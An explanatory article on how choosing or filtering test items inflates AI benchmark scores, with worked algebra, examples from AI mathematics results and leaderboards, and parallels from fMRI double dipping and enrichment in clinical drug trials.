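# How selecting test items inflates AI capability claims, and what clinical trials teach about it

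## What a capability score claims and how test items are chosen

A capability score summarizes how well an AI system did on a test, usually as the percentage of test inputs it handled correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and safety researchers and governments use them to judge what a system could do if misused. The tests, which researchers call benchmarks, may contain ten problems or many thousands.

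No benchmark covers every input a system will receive in use, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. The score depends on that choice as well as on the system. If the system was already likely to get the chosen inputs right, the score overstates how well it will perform for users.

### A translation system with two scores

An *item* is one test input with its scoring rule, such as a question and its answer key, or a coding task and the checks the code must pass. The *target population* is all the inputs a capability claim is about, tested or not. An *item filter* is any rule or habit that determines which inputs enter a test or stay in its score.

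Suppose a company wants software to translate its customers' letters, and last month's letters contain 1,000 sentences. Those sentences are the target population. The software first parses each sentence, which means working out its grammatical structure, and succeeds on 600. The engineers test it on those 600, because the rest trigger an error message and clutter the results. The software translates 540 correctly, and the engineers report 90% accuracy.

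That 90% is the *selected score*, the success rate on the items that passed the filter. The *pass fraction*, the share of the target population that passes the filter, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. On the other 400 sentences, the software falls back on swapping words one at a time and gets 40 right. Its *full-population score*, the success rate over the whole target population, is therefore 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. Both scores are correct. In real evaluations, the full-population score is usually unknown, because measuring it would mean testing the inputs that the filter removed.

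### Existence, rate and comparison claims

How much harm the filter does depends on what the engineers go on to say. An *existence claim* is that a system can do something at all. If the software correctly translates one sentence with four nested clauses, then it can translate such a sentence, however many others the engineers threw away. A *rate claim* is about how often the system succeeds, and here the filter has turned 58% into 90%. A *comparison claim* is that one system does better than another, and a filter can reverse it. Suppose a rival product, system B, does no parsing and so copes better with the awkward sentences:

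| | 600 sentences that A can parse | Other 400 sentences | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 540 (90%) | 40 (10%) | 580 (58%) |
| System B | 510 (85%) | 190 (47.5%) | 700 (70%) |

System A wins by five points on the test and loses by twelve on the letters.

Research mathematics provided real cases in 2026, when AI systems began to settle open problems in large numbers. In October OpenAI released a batch of new results from an internal model, along with statistics on the number of problems attempted (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The batch held 372 sets of related results from about 4,000 attempts, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). As an existence claim, a correct proof of an open conjecture stands regardless of what happened on the other 3,600 problems. The success rate is about 9%. *On mass-produced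 math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as special cases, so the rate falls to about 6% if only full solutions count. It also points out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The gap could come from a harder list of problems as easily as from a difference between the models, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the problems on each list were chosen.

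The same model can score very differently on different items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested a pre-release version of the model on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and the model settled two, or 3%. Bloom, who curates a website of Erdős's open questions, had picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. Item choice does not explain the whole gap between 70% and 3%, because the grading also differed. *FrontierMath Erdős* required proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, while First Proof's referees graded written solutions. Neither percentage is GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate at research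 mathematics, and the 3% is probably lower than its rate on all 652 problems would be, because Bloom's selection favoured hard ones.

Existence claims are robust to filtering only if the success is genuine. One right answer on a multiple-choice test with four options proves very little, because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. Claims that a model cannot solve a problem are not robust in this way. GPT-6 Astra failed on problem 548 in the benchmark run, which had a budget of $300 per attempt, but proved the same conjecture in another attempt that cost $363. Concluding from the benchmark run that the model could not solve the problem would have been a mistake.

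Filtering test items against one system can make comparison claims unreliable, because it can handicap that system and leave its rivals unaffected. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a case with legal multiple-choice questions. If a model can answer an item from the options alone, with the question hidden, that is a sign the item is badly written. The researchers filtered their items until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored only 20.4% with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, then answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly under the same condition. Part of that 31-point gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the gap doesn't measure that difference, because the filter specifically removed items that Haiku could guess.

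### From the world to the headline number

An input can drop out at several points before it counts towards a published score. First, someone has to be able to pose it and grade the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom could use a conjecture only if Lean's mathematical library had the definitions needed to state it, or would have them after a few short additions. They describe two much narrower benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, which accept only problems whose solution is a concrete object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems require a general proof instead.

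Which problems can be graded sometimes depends on what other people happen to have prepared. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the 353 were the statements that contributors to an open-source library had already translated into Lean. The 2.5% success rate therefore applies to that collection, not to open Erdős problems in general.

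Benchmark developers often choose items for convenience. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12.3% took their items entirely from readily available datasets. Only 7.0% relied solely on random draws from a defined space of tasks. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model does with larger numbers.

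Many benchmark builders then apply a *trial-run filter*, which keeps or drops each item according to how a model or a person did on it in an earlier attempt. The builders of *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, generated 2,200 questions and ran four models on them. They kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the models answered correctly, then reviewed those by hand. The published counts imply that the four models averaged 36% on the 1,013. Since at least three models answered each discarded question correctly, the average over all 2,200 must be between 57% and 71%. Here the filter lowers the score, which suits builders who want a test that current models have not mastered.

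Trial runs on people can have the opposite effect. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of expert-written science questions, includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly. This rule removes questions with a faulty answer key, but it also removes sound questions hard enough that a specialist gets them wrong.

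Selection can continue after scoring. GPT-6 Astra settled a third conjecture in the FrontierMath Erdős run, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. They had metered the model's spending at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so that solution had cost $405, over the $300 limit. The correction could only remove successes, because an attempt that failed with too much money would also have failed with less. They concede that the model saw the wrong balance while it worked and might have spent its budget differently with the right one. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a much larger revision, correcting errors in 42% of the problems in its original FrontierMath benchmark and leaving a set of 338.

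The last decision is what to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of AI results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not." They call the outcome "a numerator without a denominator". Early in 2026, individual solutions to Erdős problems were drawing wide attention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of attempts showed a success rate of one to two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems.

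Even a published denominator may be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős problems marked "open" and reported 13 successes. According to the survey, this should not be read as a success rate, because the 13 include answers the system found in existing literature, and because the "open" labels came from a database and nobody had independently checked all 700.

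### Why the filter is hard to see

Recalculating a score can expose an arithmetic mistake but not the filtering of test items, because the score is correct for the items that were kept. Anyone who reruns the translation test on the same 600 sentences will get 90% again, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear which of the two they mean. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins of error, because a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different result. For the translation engineers, however, "similar"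 sentences are other sentences that the software can parse, so a wider margin accounts for chance in drawing the 600 but not for the absence of the 400.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists poorly specified item selection among the main failings of current benchmarks, and argues that reporting only overall scores hides such failings. It proposes releasing every item with every model's response. That would expose faulty questions and suspicious patterns of answers, but it would leave out the candidate items that were rejected before testing. To check how items were chosen, outsiders would also need those rejected candidates, or at least a count of them and the rule that excluded them.

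Such rules are easy to miss even when they are written down. Adamczewski and Bloom are unusually open about their methods, yet they explain the discarded solution in a footnote. Other filters are unwritten habits, like skipping inputs that crash the test script, and the people who follow them may never think of them as selection. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about how well the items represent the intended range of tasks. An evaluator can answer it only if someone recorded how the items were chosen.

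### Contamination, picking the best model version, and validity

Two better-known problems also inflate scores. The first is contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have to work out. The usual remedy is to use fresh items, but this doesn't correct for a filter on which items are chosen. For example, no proof of any of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős was known in August 2026, so a model trained before then had none to memorise, but one mathematician still selected those 68 from 652.

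Developers can also inflate a score by choosing among models instead of items. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 team, which submitted 27 private variants of the model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Scores vary partly by chance, so the highest-scoring variant tends to look better than it is, even on a representative set of items. It may also differ from the version released to the public.

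Researchers sort such threats by the kind of validity they damage. Gevers and colleagues give the usual definitions. Internal validity means that the results come from the thing under study and not from an outside factor. External validity means that the results carry over to other domains and real-world use. Construct validity means that the task and its scoring capture the ability they are supposed to measure.

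An item filter mainly threatens external validity, though the type of validity at stake depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a tight limit on how much text an agent may process. The limit undermines internal validity if the test is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks. If the test is meant to measure that agent under that limit, the only doubt is whether the result holds elsewhere. Evaluators should therefore state the scope of a claim along with the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supplies model wording in which evaluators name the context they expect a finding to extend to and cite their sampling method as a reason.

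Drug trials are a useful comparison because their designers have long selected patients on purpose. They use enrichment, which means choosing people in whom any effect will be easier to detect, and run-in periods, which means giving everyone the drug or a placebo before randomisation and then excluding some of them. Trial designers have therefore had to work out when such selection is legitimate, how it distorts the result and what they must disclose.

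## How much a filter on test items changes a score

A filter's effect on a score depends on how many inputs it removes and how differently the system performs on them. When both are known, simple algebra gives the effect.

### The inflation identity

Let c be the pass fraction, p₁ the selected score and p₀ the success rate on the inputs that the filter removed. The full-population score, p, is the average of the two success rates, weighted by the share of inputs behind each:

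p = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀

Subtracting p from p₁ gives the inflation:

p₁ − p = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a developer tests a coding assistant only on the 60% of users' requests that come with automatic checks, and the assistant succeeds on 85% of them. It would succeed on 20% of the other requests. Its score on all requests would be 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.59, so the reported 85% is 26 points too high. The identity gives the same 26 points, as 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.26. It also gives the 32-point gap in the translation example, as 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.32.

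A filter does not change the score if it removes nothing, or if the system does equally well on the inputs removed and the inputs kept. Discarding 95% of inputs at random therefore leaves the score unchanged on average. A filter lowers the score if the system would have done better on the removed inputs, as with ARCH-B, whose builders dropped the questions that most of their trial models got right.

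*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a more general version for any sample average. The error equals the covariance between a unit's value and whether it entered the sample, divided by the share of the population that entered. For pass-or-fail items the covariance is c(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀), and dividing by c gives the formula above. Meng then rewrites the error as the product of the correlation between value and inclusion, a term that depends only on the share included, and the standard deviation of the values. Because the result is pure algebra, it holds however the sample was chosen. In the coding example the correlation is about 0.65, which is very large by the standards of survey research.

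### Filters based on an earlier run

The identity requires p₀, which developers seldom know, but for a trial-run filter they can calculate the expected inflation from how much the items vary in difficulty.

A language model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, so each item has its own success probability, θ. Let μ be the average of θ over all the items and σ² its variance, meaning the average squared distance from μ. Suppose a developer runs the model once and keeps only the items it solved. An item with θ = 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in, and an item with θ = 0.1 has a 10% chance, so the kept set leans towards easy items. On a fresh run, the expected score is the average of θ weighted by θ itself:

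(μ² + σ²)/μ = μ + σ²/μ

This assumes that the model has not changed and that luck on one run has no bearing on luck in the next.

Suppose the model's chance of success varies across items according to a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0625. About 40% of items have less than a one-in-ten chance of success, and only 18% have a better than even chance. After filtering, the expected score on a fresh run is 0.25 + 0.0625/0.25 = 0.50, so the filter doubles the score from 25% to 50%. If the developer reports the filtering run instead, the score is 100%, because the filter removed every item the model failed.

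A stricter filter inflates the score more. If the developer runs the model twice and keeps only the items it solved both times, the expected score on a third run is 62.5%.

Beta distributions are a common choice for this purpose. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses one to model how a language model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses one to predict how often a model will succeed at least once in several attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to fit one by running each problem many times and counting the problems in each band of success rates. The formula μ + σ²/μ also holds for any other distribution.

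The 75-point gap between 25% and 100% has two sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a test result into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. In the Beta example these are 0.0625 and 0.125, and dividing each by μ gives 25 points and 50 points. The 50 points come from luck on the filtering run and disappear when the developer reruns the kept items. The 25 points remain on every rerun because the kept items are easier for this model.

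A fresh run on the selected items removes more of the inflation when the model's successes vary from run to run. If every item had the same 25% chance of success, the score would fall back to 25%. If the model always solved the same quarter of the items and never solved the rest, it would score 100% again, still 75 points too high.

### Regression to the mean

Some developers do the opposite and keep the items that the model failed, perhaps to see whether a new prompt helps. The expected score on a fresh run is then μ − σ²/(1 − μ), which is 16.7% in the Beta example. With 1,000 items, the expected counts are:

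| Result of first run | Items | Solved on second run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| Failed | 750 | 125 (16.7%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

The model has not changed, and it solves 250 items each time. But a developer who looks only at the 750 failures from the first run will see the score rise from 0 to 16.7%, and may credit the new prompt. The developer can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old prompt on the same failures and counting only the new prompt's improvement over that rerun.

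This is regression to the mean: when people select cases for an extreme result, the next result tends to be closer to the average. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Francis Galton described it more than a century ago after finding that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves. The article warns that without a comparison group, people can easily mistake it for the effect of a health programme. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar mistake, in which researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons after a treatment, then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have become more active.

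A result combines a stable part with luck, so selecting cases by their results selects for both. Averaging over many selected cases doesn't cancel the luck, because their luck tends to run in the same direction. *Regressive research* illustrates this with studies of unconscious perception, in which researchers select participants who seemed unaware of a stimulus and check whether it affected them anyway. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be ordinary participants, many of whom had noticed the stimulus, and their normal performance would look like unconscious perception.

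Regression to the mean also works backwards in time. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* notes that cases with extreme scores in a replication had more moderate scores the first time. In the table, the model solved 250 items on the second run, but only 125 of those on the first. Concluding that it had improved on these 250 items would be as wrong as concluding that it had got worse at the 250 it solved on the first run.

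### How a filter can create a winner

Suppose systems A and B are equally good overall but have different strengths. Of 1,000 items, 500 favour A, which solves each with probability 80% against B's 20%. The other 500 favour B by the same margin. Both systems score 50% on the full set. An evaluator now runs A once, keeps the items it solved, and tests both systems afresh on those:

| | Items | Kept because A solved them | A solves on fresh run | B solves on fresh run |
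|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items favouring A | 500 | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Items favouring B | 500 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 340 (68%) | 160 (32%) |

The filter has turned a tie into a 36-point win for A. Keeping the items that A failed would produce the reverse, 32% for A and 68% for B. The filter lowered B's score even though the evaluator never ran B during the filtering, because four-fifths of the remaining items are of the kind that B tends to fail.

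Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, observed this effect in real models. They used each of 18 language models in turn to remove easy examples from existing tests, then compared the models' rankings before and after. No model rose in rank on a test filtered with the same underlying model, and all except the weakest fell several places. The rankings of other models also changed, though some of that was probably chance. On two of the four tests, strong filters left nearly all the models with similar scores, so a few answers could change the order.

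How much a filter distorts a score depends on how closely the filtering model's strengths match those of the systems under test. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, tested whether using models to help choose items lowered the scores of related models, and found that the effect was negligible for OpenAI's and Google's models.

### Why more items do not remove the error

A confidence interval describes how much a score might have differed with another draw of items from the same source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the variance of a score as the sum of two parts, one from the choice of items and one from randomness in the answers, divided by the number of items, so the variance shrinks as the test grows. The inflation identity does not contain the number of items, so making the test longer does not by itself reduce the inflation.

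In the coding example, a test of 400 requests that passed the filter would give a score of about 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81.5% to 88.5%. With 10,000 such requests, the interval narrows to 84.3%–85.7%. The score across all requests is still 59%, so the larger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. Extra items help if they come from the 40% of requests that the filter removed.

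Picking the best of many models also inflates the top score, but this error shrinks as tasks are added. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards, where the top model's score usually reflects luck as well as ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Their correction repeatedly resamples the tasks on the leaderboard, so it cannot account for tasks that were never included.

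Opinion surveys show how large selection errors can be even with plenty of data. In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. By May, the survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 points, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points.

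Even a weak correlation between people's answers and their chance of being counted can make a large sample much less accurate. For a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely to be counted. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a biased estimate.

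### Circular analysis in neuroscience

A trial-run filter selects on the outcome, because whether an item counts depends on the result that the score is supposed to measure. The same error occurs in neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only those that look interesting. In 2009, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose the voxels and to measure the effect in them. It found at least one such analysis in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small.

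The change can also be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used data from volunteers in a scanner who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers chose voxels using all the data before dividing the data into a training half and a test half. A program could apparently tell from the brain activity both what kind of object the volunteers saw and which judgement they were making, with over 90% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, so the first analysis had exaggerated it. Accuracy for the judgement fell to chance, which left no evidence that the program could detect it.

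In another demonstration, which resembles the contest between A and B, the researchers simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The test found a stronger response to A in 20 of 100 simulations, although it should give a false alarm only 5% of the time. The selection had favoured voxels where random noise boosted the response to A.

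For *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) surveyed researchers who had reported strong links between brain activity and personality or emotion. They received replies about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show how this can inflate a correlation, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures at an Alaskan weather station with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. When they kept only the stocks that matched best, the average correlation was −0.87, but it would be worthless for predicting prices.

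Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but disputed the main cause, blaming small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small study, a correlation has to be very high to pass a strict threshold, and few correlations are that high without luck. On this account, the inflation could be even worse than Vul and colleagues thought.

The standard remedy, which AI researchers can also use, is to select test items with one part of the data and measure with another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes screening 11 candidate benchmarks for a study of how results change when customers switch between commercial models. The researchers ran three models ten times on 30 items from each benchmark, looking for benchmarks on which models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and left these runs out of the main analysis. Button (2019), in *Double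 dipping revisited*, argues that researchers must also show that they settled on the selection rule before collecting the data, and that the best way to do so is to register the plan publicly in advance.

Even this remedy is incomplete for a claim about a whole target population. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish distorted estimates from selective reporting of accurate ones, and their paper deals only with distortion. A neuroscientist who selects a brain region and measures it again with new data usually wants to know about that region, so the new measurement answers the question. A developer who reruns the kept items in the Beta example gets an accurate 50% for those items, but the model's success rate on all the items is 25%. The developer would have to run the model on the items that the filter removed to find the 25%.

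## Enrichment in drug trials

Trial designers rarely enrol a random sample of people with a disease, because they want to learn whether a drug works and its effect is easier to see in some patients than in others. *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines enrichment as "the prospective use of any patient characteristic" to select people in whom a trial is more likely to detect the drug's effect, if it has one. Temple, then a senior FDA official, said in the talk *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2013) that almost every trial uses some kind of enrichment.

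### What each kind of enrichment changes

FDA describes three kinds of enrichment. The mildest reduces variability. Designers might enrol only people whose blood pressure is steady from one visit to the next, or exclude anyone who takes a similar drug. In the simplest case the drug works no better in these patients, so its absolute and relative effects stay the same, but less noise makes them easier to detect. FDA warns that such exclusions can leave a trial with little information about elderly people or people with several illnesses, who will take the drug once it is on sale.

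Prognostic enrichment means choosing patients who are likely to have the event the drug is meant to prevent. Suppose a drug halves the death rate, from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The relative reduction is the same, but the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points in the first group and half a point in the second. Doctors would have to treat 20 high-risk patients or 200 low-risk patients to prevent one death. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect needs about 1,160 high-risk patients or 12,500 low-risk ones.

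The relative effect doesn't always stay constant. Enalapril, a drug for heart failure, reduced deaths by 40% in a trial of 253 very ill patients. In the placebo group, 44% died within six months. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people and found smaller relative and absolute effects.

Predictive enrichment means choosing patients who are more likely to respond to the drug, which can increase both the absolute and the relative effect. Researchers often choose them by a marker, such as a tumour mutation. In an early study of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, 11 of 16 patients with a particular BRAF mutation responded, compared with none of the 5 without it. The main trial then enrolled only patients with the mutation. Testing an AI system on inputs it is likely to get right is most similar to this kind of enrichment.

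### How much a marker saves

Let π be the share of patients who have the marker, and suppose the drug has an effect δ in them. If it has a fraction r of that effect in everyone else, the average effect in an unselected group is:

πδ + (1 − π)rδ = δ[π + (1 − π)r]

This is the same weighted average as in the inflation identity, with treatment effects in place of success rates. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An unselected trial therefore needs more patients than a marker-positive trial by a factor of:

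1/[π + (1 − π)r]²

If a quarter of patients have the marker and the others get no benefit, the factor is 1/0.25² = 16. If the others get half the benefit, the factor is 1/0.625², or about 2.6. Both figures match the FDA's table, which assumes that the marker test is always right.

Designers also have to find the marker-positive patients. To enrol 100 of them when a quarter of people have the marker, they must screen about 400. Simon, in *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials*, therefore compares the designs by the number of people screened as well as the number randomised. The table gives the patients an unselected trial must randomise for each patient that a marker-positive trial randomises or screens:

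| Share with marker | Others get no benefit: per patient randomised | Others get no benefit: per patient screened | Others get half the benefit: per patient randomised | Others get half the benefit: per patient screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

A figure below 1 means that the marker-positive trial must screen more people than the unselected trial would randomise. Selecting by marker greatly reduces the number of patients to randomise when few people have the marker and the drug does nothing for people without it. *Theranostics approach in drug development* points out that at 95% prevalence, selection reduces that number by only about a tenth, even if the drug does nothing for the others.

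Simon gives an example in which a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug halves their death rate. A trial of 107 marker-positive patients has a 90% chance of detecting the effect. An unselected trial recruiting for the same length of time would enrol 427 patients, but would have only a 45% chance if the drug does nothing for patients without the marker. If the drug cuts their death rate by even 20%, however, the unselected trial's chance rises to 92.5%, and selecting patients by the marker is no longer worthwhile.

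### Trastuzumab

The best-known case is trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that blocks HER2, a receptor that helps cells grow. About 25% of breast cancers have too much HER2, according to the FDA, though *FDA 2025 Cancer Drug Approvals* (Jørgensen, 2026) puts the figure at about 20%. In early studies, tumours with low HER2 levels barely responded, so the main trials in advanced cancer enrolled only women whose tumours had high levels.

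One of these trials randomly assigned 469 women to chemotherapy with or without trastuzumab. *Infused Therapy and Survival in Older Patients Diagnosed with Metastatic Breast Cancer* reports median survival of 25.1 months with the drug and 20.3 months without it, a gain of about five months. FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months in unselected patients. The dilution formula gives roughly 1.25 months, if women without high HER2 get no benefit. By the same formula, an unselected trial would have needed about 7,500 women for the same chance of detecting the effect.

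Selection also changed the balance of benefit and harm, because trastuzumab can damage the heart. In an unselected group, about three-quarters of patients would have faced that risk without benefiting, and the FDA says the drug might have been hard to approve. The agency approved it in 1998, together with a test for HER2.

### Why the selected result is valid

An enriched trial selects patients first, then randomly assigns them to get the drug or not. The two groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, which statistical tests can account for. FDA concludes that enrichment generally leaves a trial's findings valid for the population it studied. The neuroscientists who double-dipped lacked this protection because they used the same data for selection and testing.

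Before randomisation, trial designers may select people who seem likely to take their pills, but the FDA does not let them drop people after randomisation for not taking them. People who take their pills reliably differ from those who don't, and researchers have linked this reliability to patients' outcomes even when the pills were placebos.

A marker that sorts patients badly makes it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo, but it does not make a useless drug look effective. Poor selection can more easily mislead trials that aim to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. If the selected patients have few events to prevent, the old drug's advantage is unlikely to show up in the results, and an inferior new drug can appear equally good.

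Randomisation protects only the comparison between groups, and many enriched trials have no control group. Ten of the 16 cancer drugs the FDA approved in 2025 relied on enriched trials, and Jørgensen lists seven of those as single-arm, meaning that everyone gets the drug. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so a high response rate is evidence that a drug has an effect, but not that the marker predicts who benefits. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* explains that marker-positive patients may have a milder disease that responds better to any treatment.

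### Patients for whom a rival drug failed

Designers can also enrich a comparison by enrolling people who did not respond to an existing drug. Suppose the existing drug works for 80% of patients and the new one for 90%. The FDA calculates that a trial would need about 600 unselected patients to detect the difference. If the trial enrolled only people for whom the existing drug had failed, and half of them responded to the new one, fewer than 40 would be enough. That trial would help doctors decide what to try next, but it would not show that the new drug is better for patients in general. Similarly, a test made up of items that one AI system failed would not show that another system is better overall.

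Trials that enroll only patients who did not respond to an older treatment must still assign some of them to that treatment. In a trial of captopril for severe high blood pressure, the standard three-drug treatment had already failed in every patient, yet about a quarter of those who stayed on it responded during the trial. About 55% responded to captopril after eight weeks, but without the comparison group, its advantage would have looked much larger than it was.

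Another trial enrolled people with osteoarthritis who had not responded to the painkiller celecoxib. Those who switched to rofecoxib improved promptly, but so did those who went back to celecoxib. If everyone had switched, the researchers would have concluded that rofecoxib helps people who don't respond to celecoxib.

### What the selected result leaves out

A trial of marker-positive patients overstates how well the drug would work in unselected ones. The average effect across all patients is the trial's effect multiplied by π + (1 − π)r, where π is the share of patients with the marker and r is the effect in patients without it as a fraction of the effect in patients with it. Screening records can supply π, but r can't be estimated from a trial that enrolled nobody without the marker. For a drug that adds an average of five months of life for the 25% of patients with a marker, the average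 gain across all patients is 1.25 months if r is zero and 3.1 months if r is one half.

A drug that helps some patients can harm others. *Evidence for Treatment-by-Biomarker interaction for FDA-approved Oncology Drugs* (Vivot, Boutron and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of cetuximab for colorectal cancer that enrolled patients with and without mutations in the KRAS gene. The drug reduced the rate of progression or death by 43% among patients without the mutations and raised it by 83% among patients with them.

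### Can doctors repeat the selection?

The FDA tells companies to consider two questions before they enrich a trial. The first is whether the selection method would identify the patients who should get the drug. A laboratory test such as the one for HER2 can do this, because a doctor can run it before prescribing. Enrolling people who are already known to respond to the drug does not. Such a trial can prove that the drug works in somebody ("you just know that there is one", as Temple put it), but it gives a doctor no way to tell whether a new patient will respond.

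This matters less when the effect shows quickly. A patient can try a painkiller and stop if the pain persists, but can't tell from taking a drug whether it has prevented a heart attack.

Even when a suitable test exists, doctors may not have access to an approved version. Jørgensen found that for four of the ten drugs from enriched trials in 2025, FDA had not approved a test for the marker by the time it approved the drug. FDA approved pembrolizumab in 2017 for tumours with certain defects in DNA repair, but did not approve tests for those defects until nearly five years later.

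Developers can ask the same question about an item filter. If the translation software can detect that it has failed to parse a sentence, the company can send that sentence to a human translator, and customers will get 90% accuracy on the rest. If the engineers chose the 600 sentences by checking which translations were correct, customers could not repeat the selection.

### Might the drug work more widely?

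The FDA's other question is whether people outside the selected group might also benefit. Trastuzumab shows how hard this can be to answer. In one trial of women with early breast cancer, a central laboratory retested the tumours and found that 174 of 1,787 did not meet the HER2 criteria. Those women still seemed to benefit, with a 66% lower rate of recurrence or death, according to *Role of HER2-Targeted Agents in Adjuvant Treatment for Breast Cancer*. But the group was small, and the researchers had not planned to analyse it separately.

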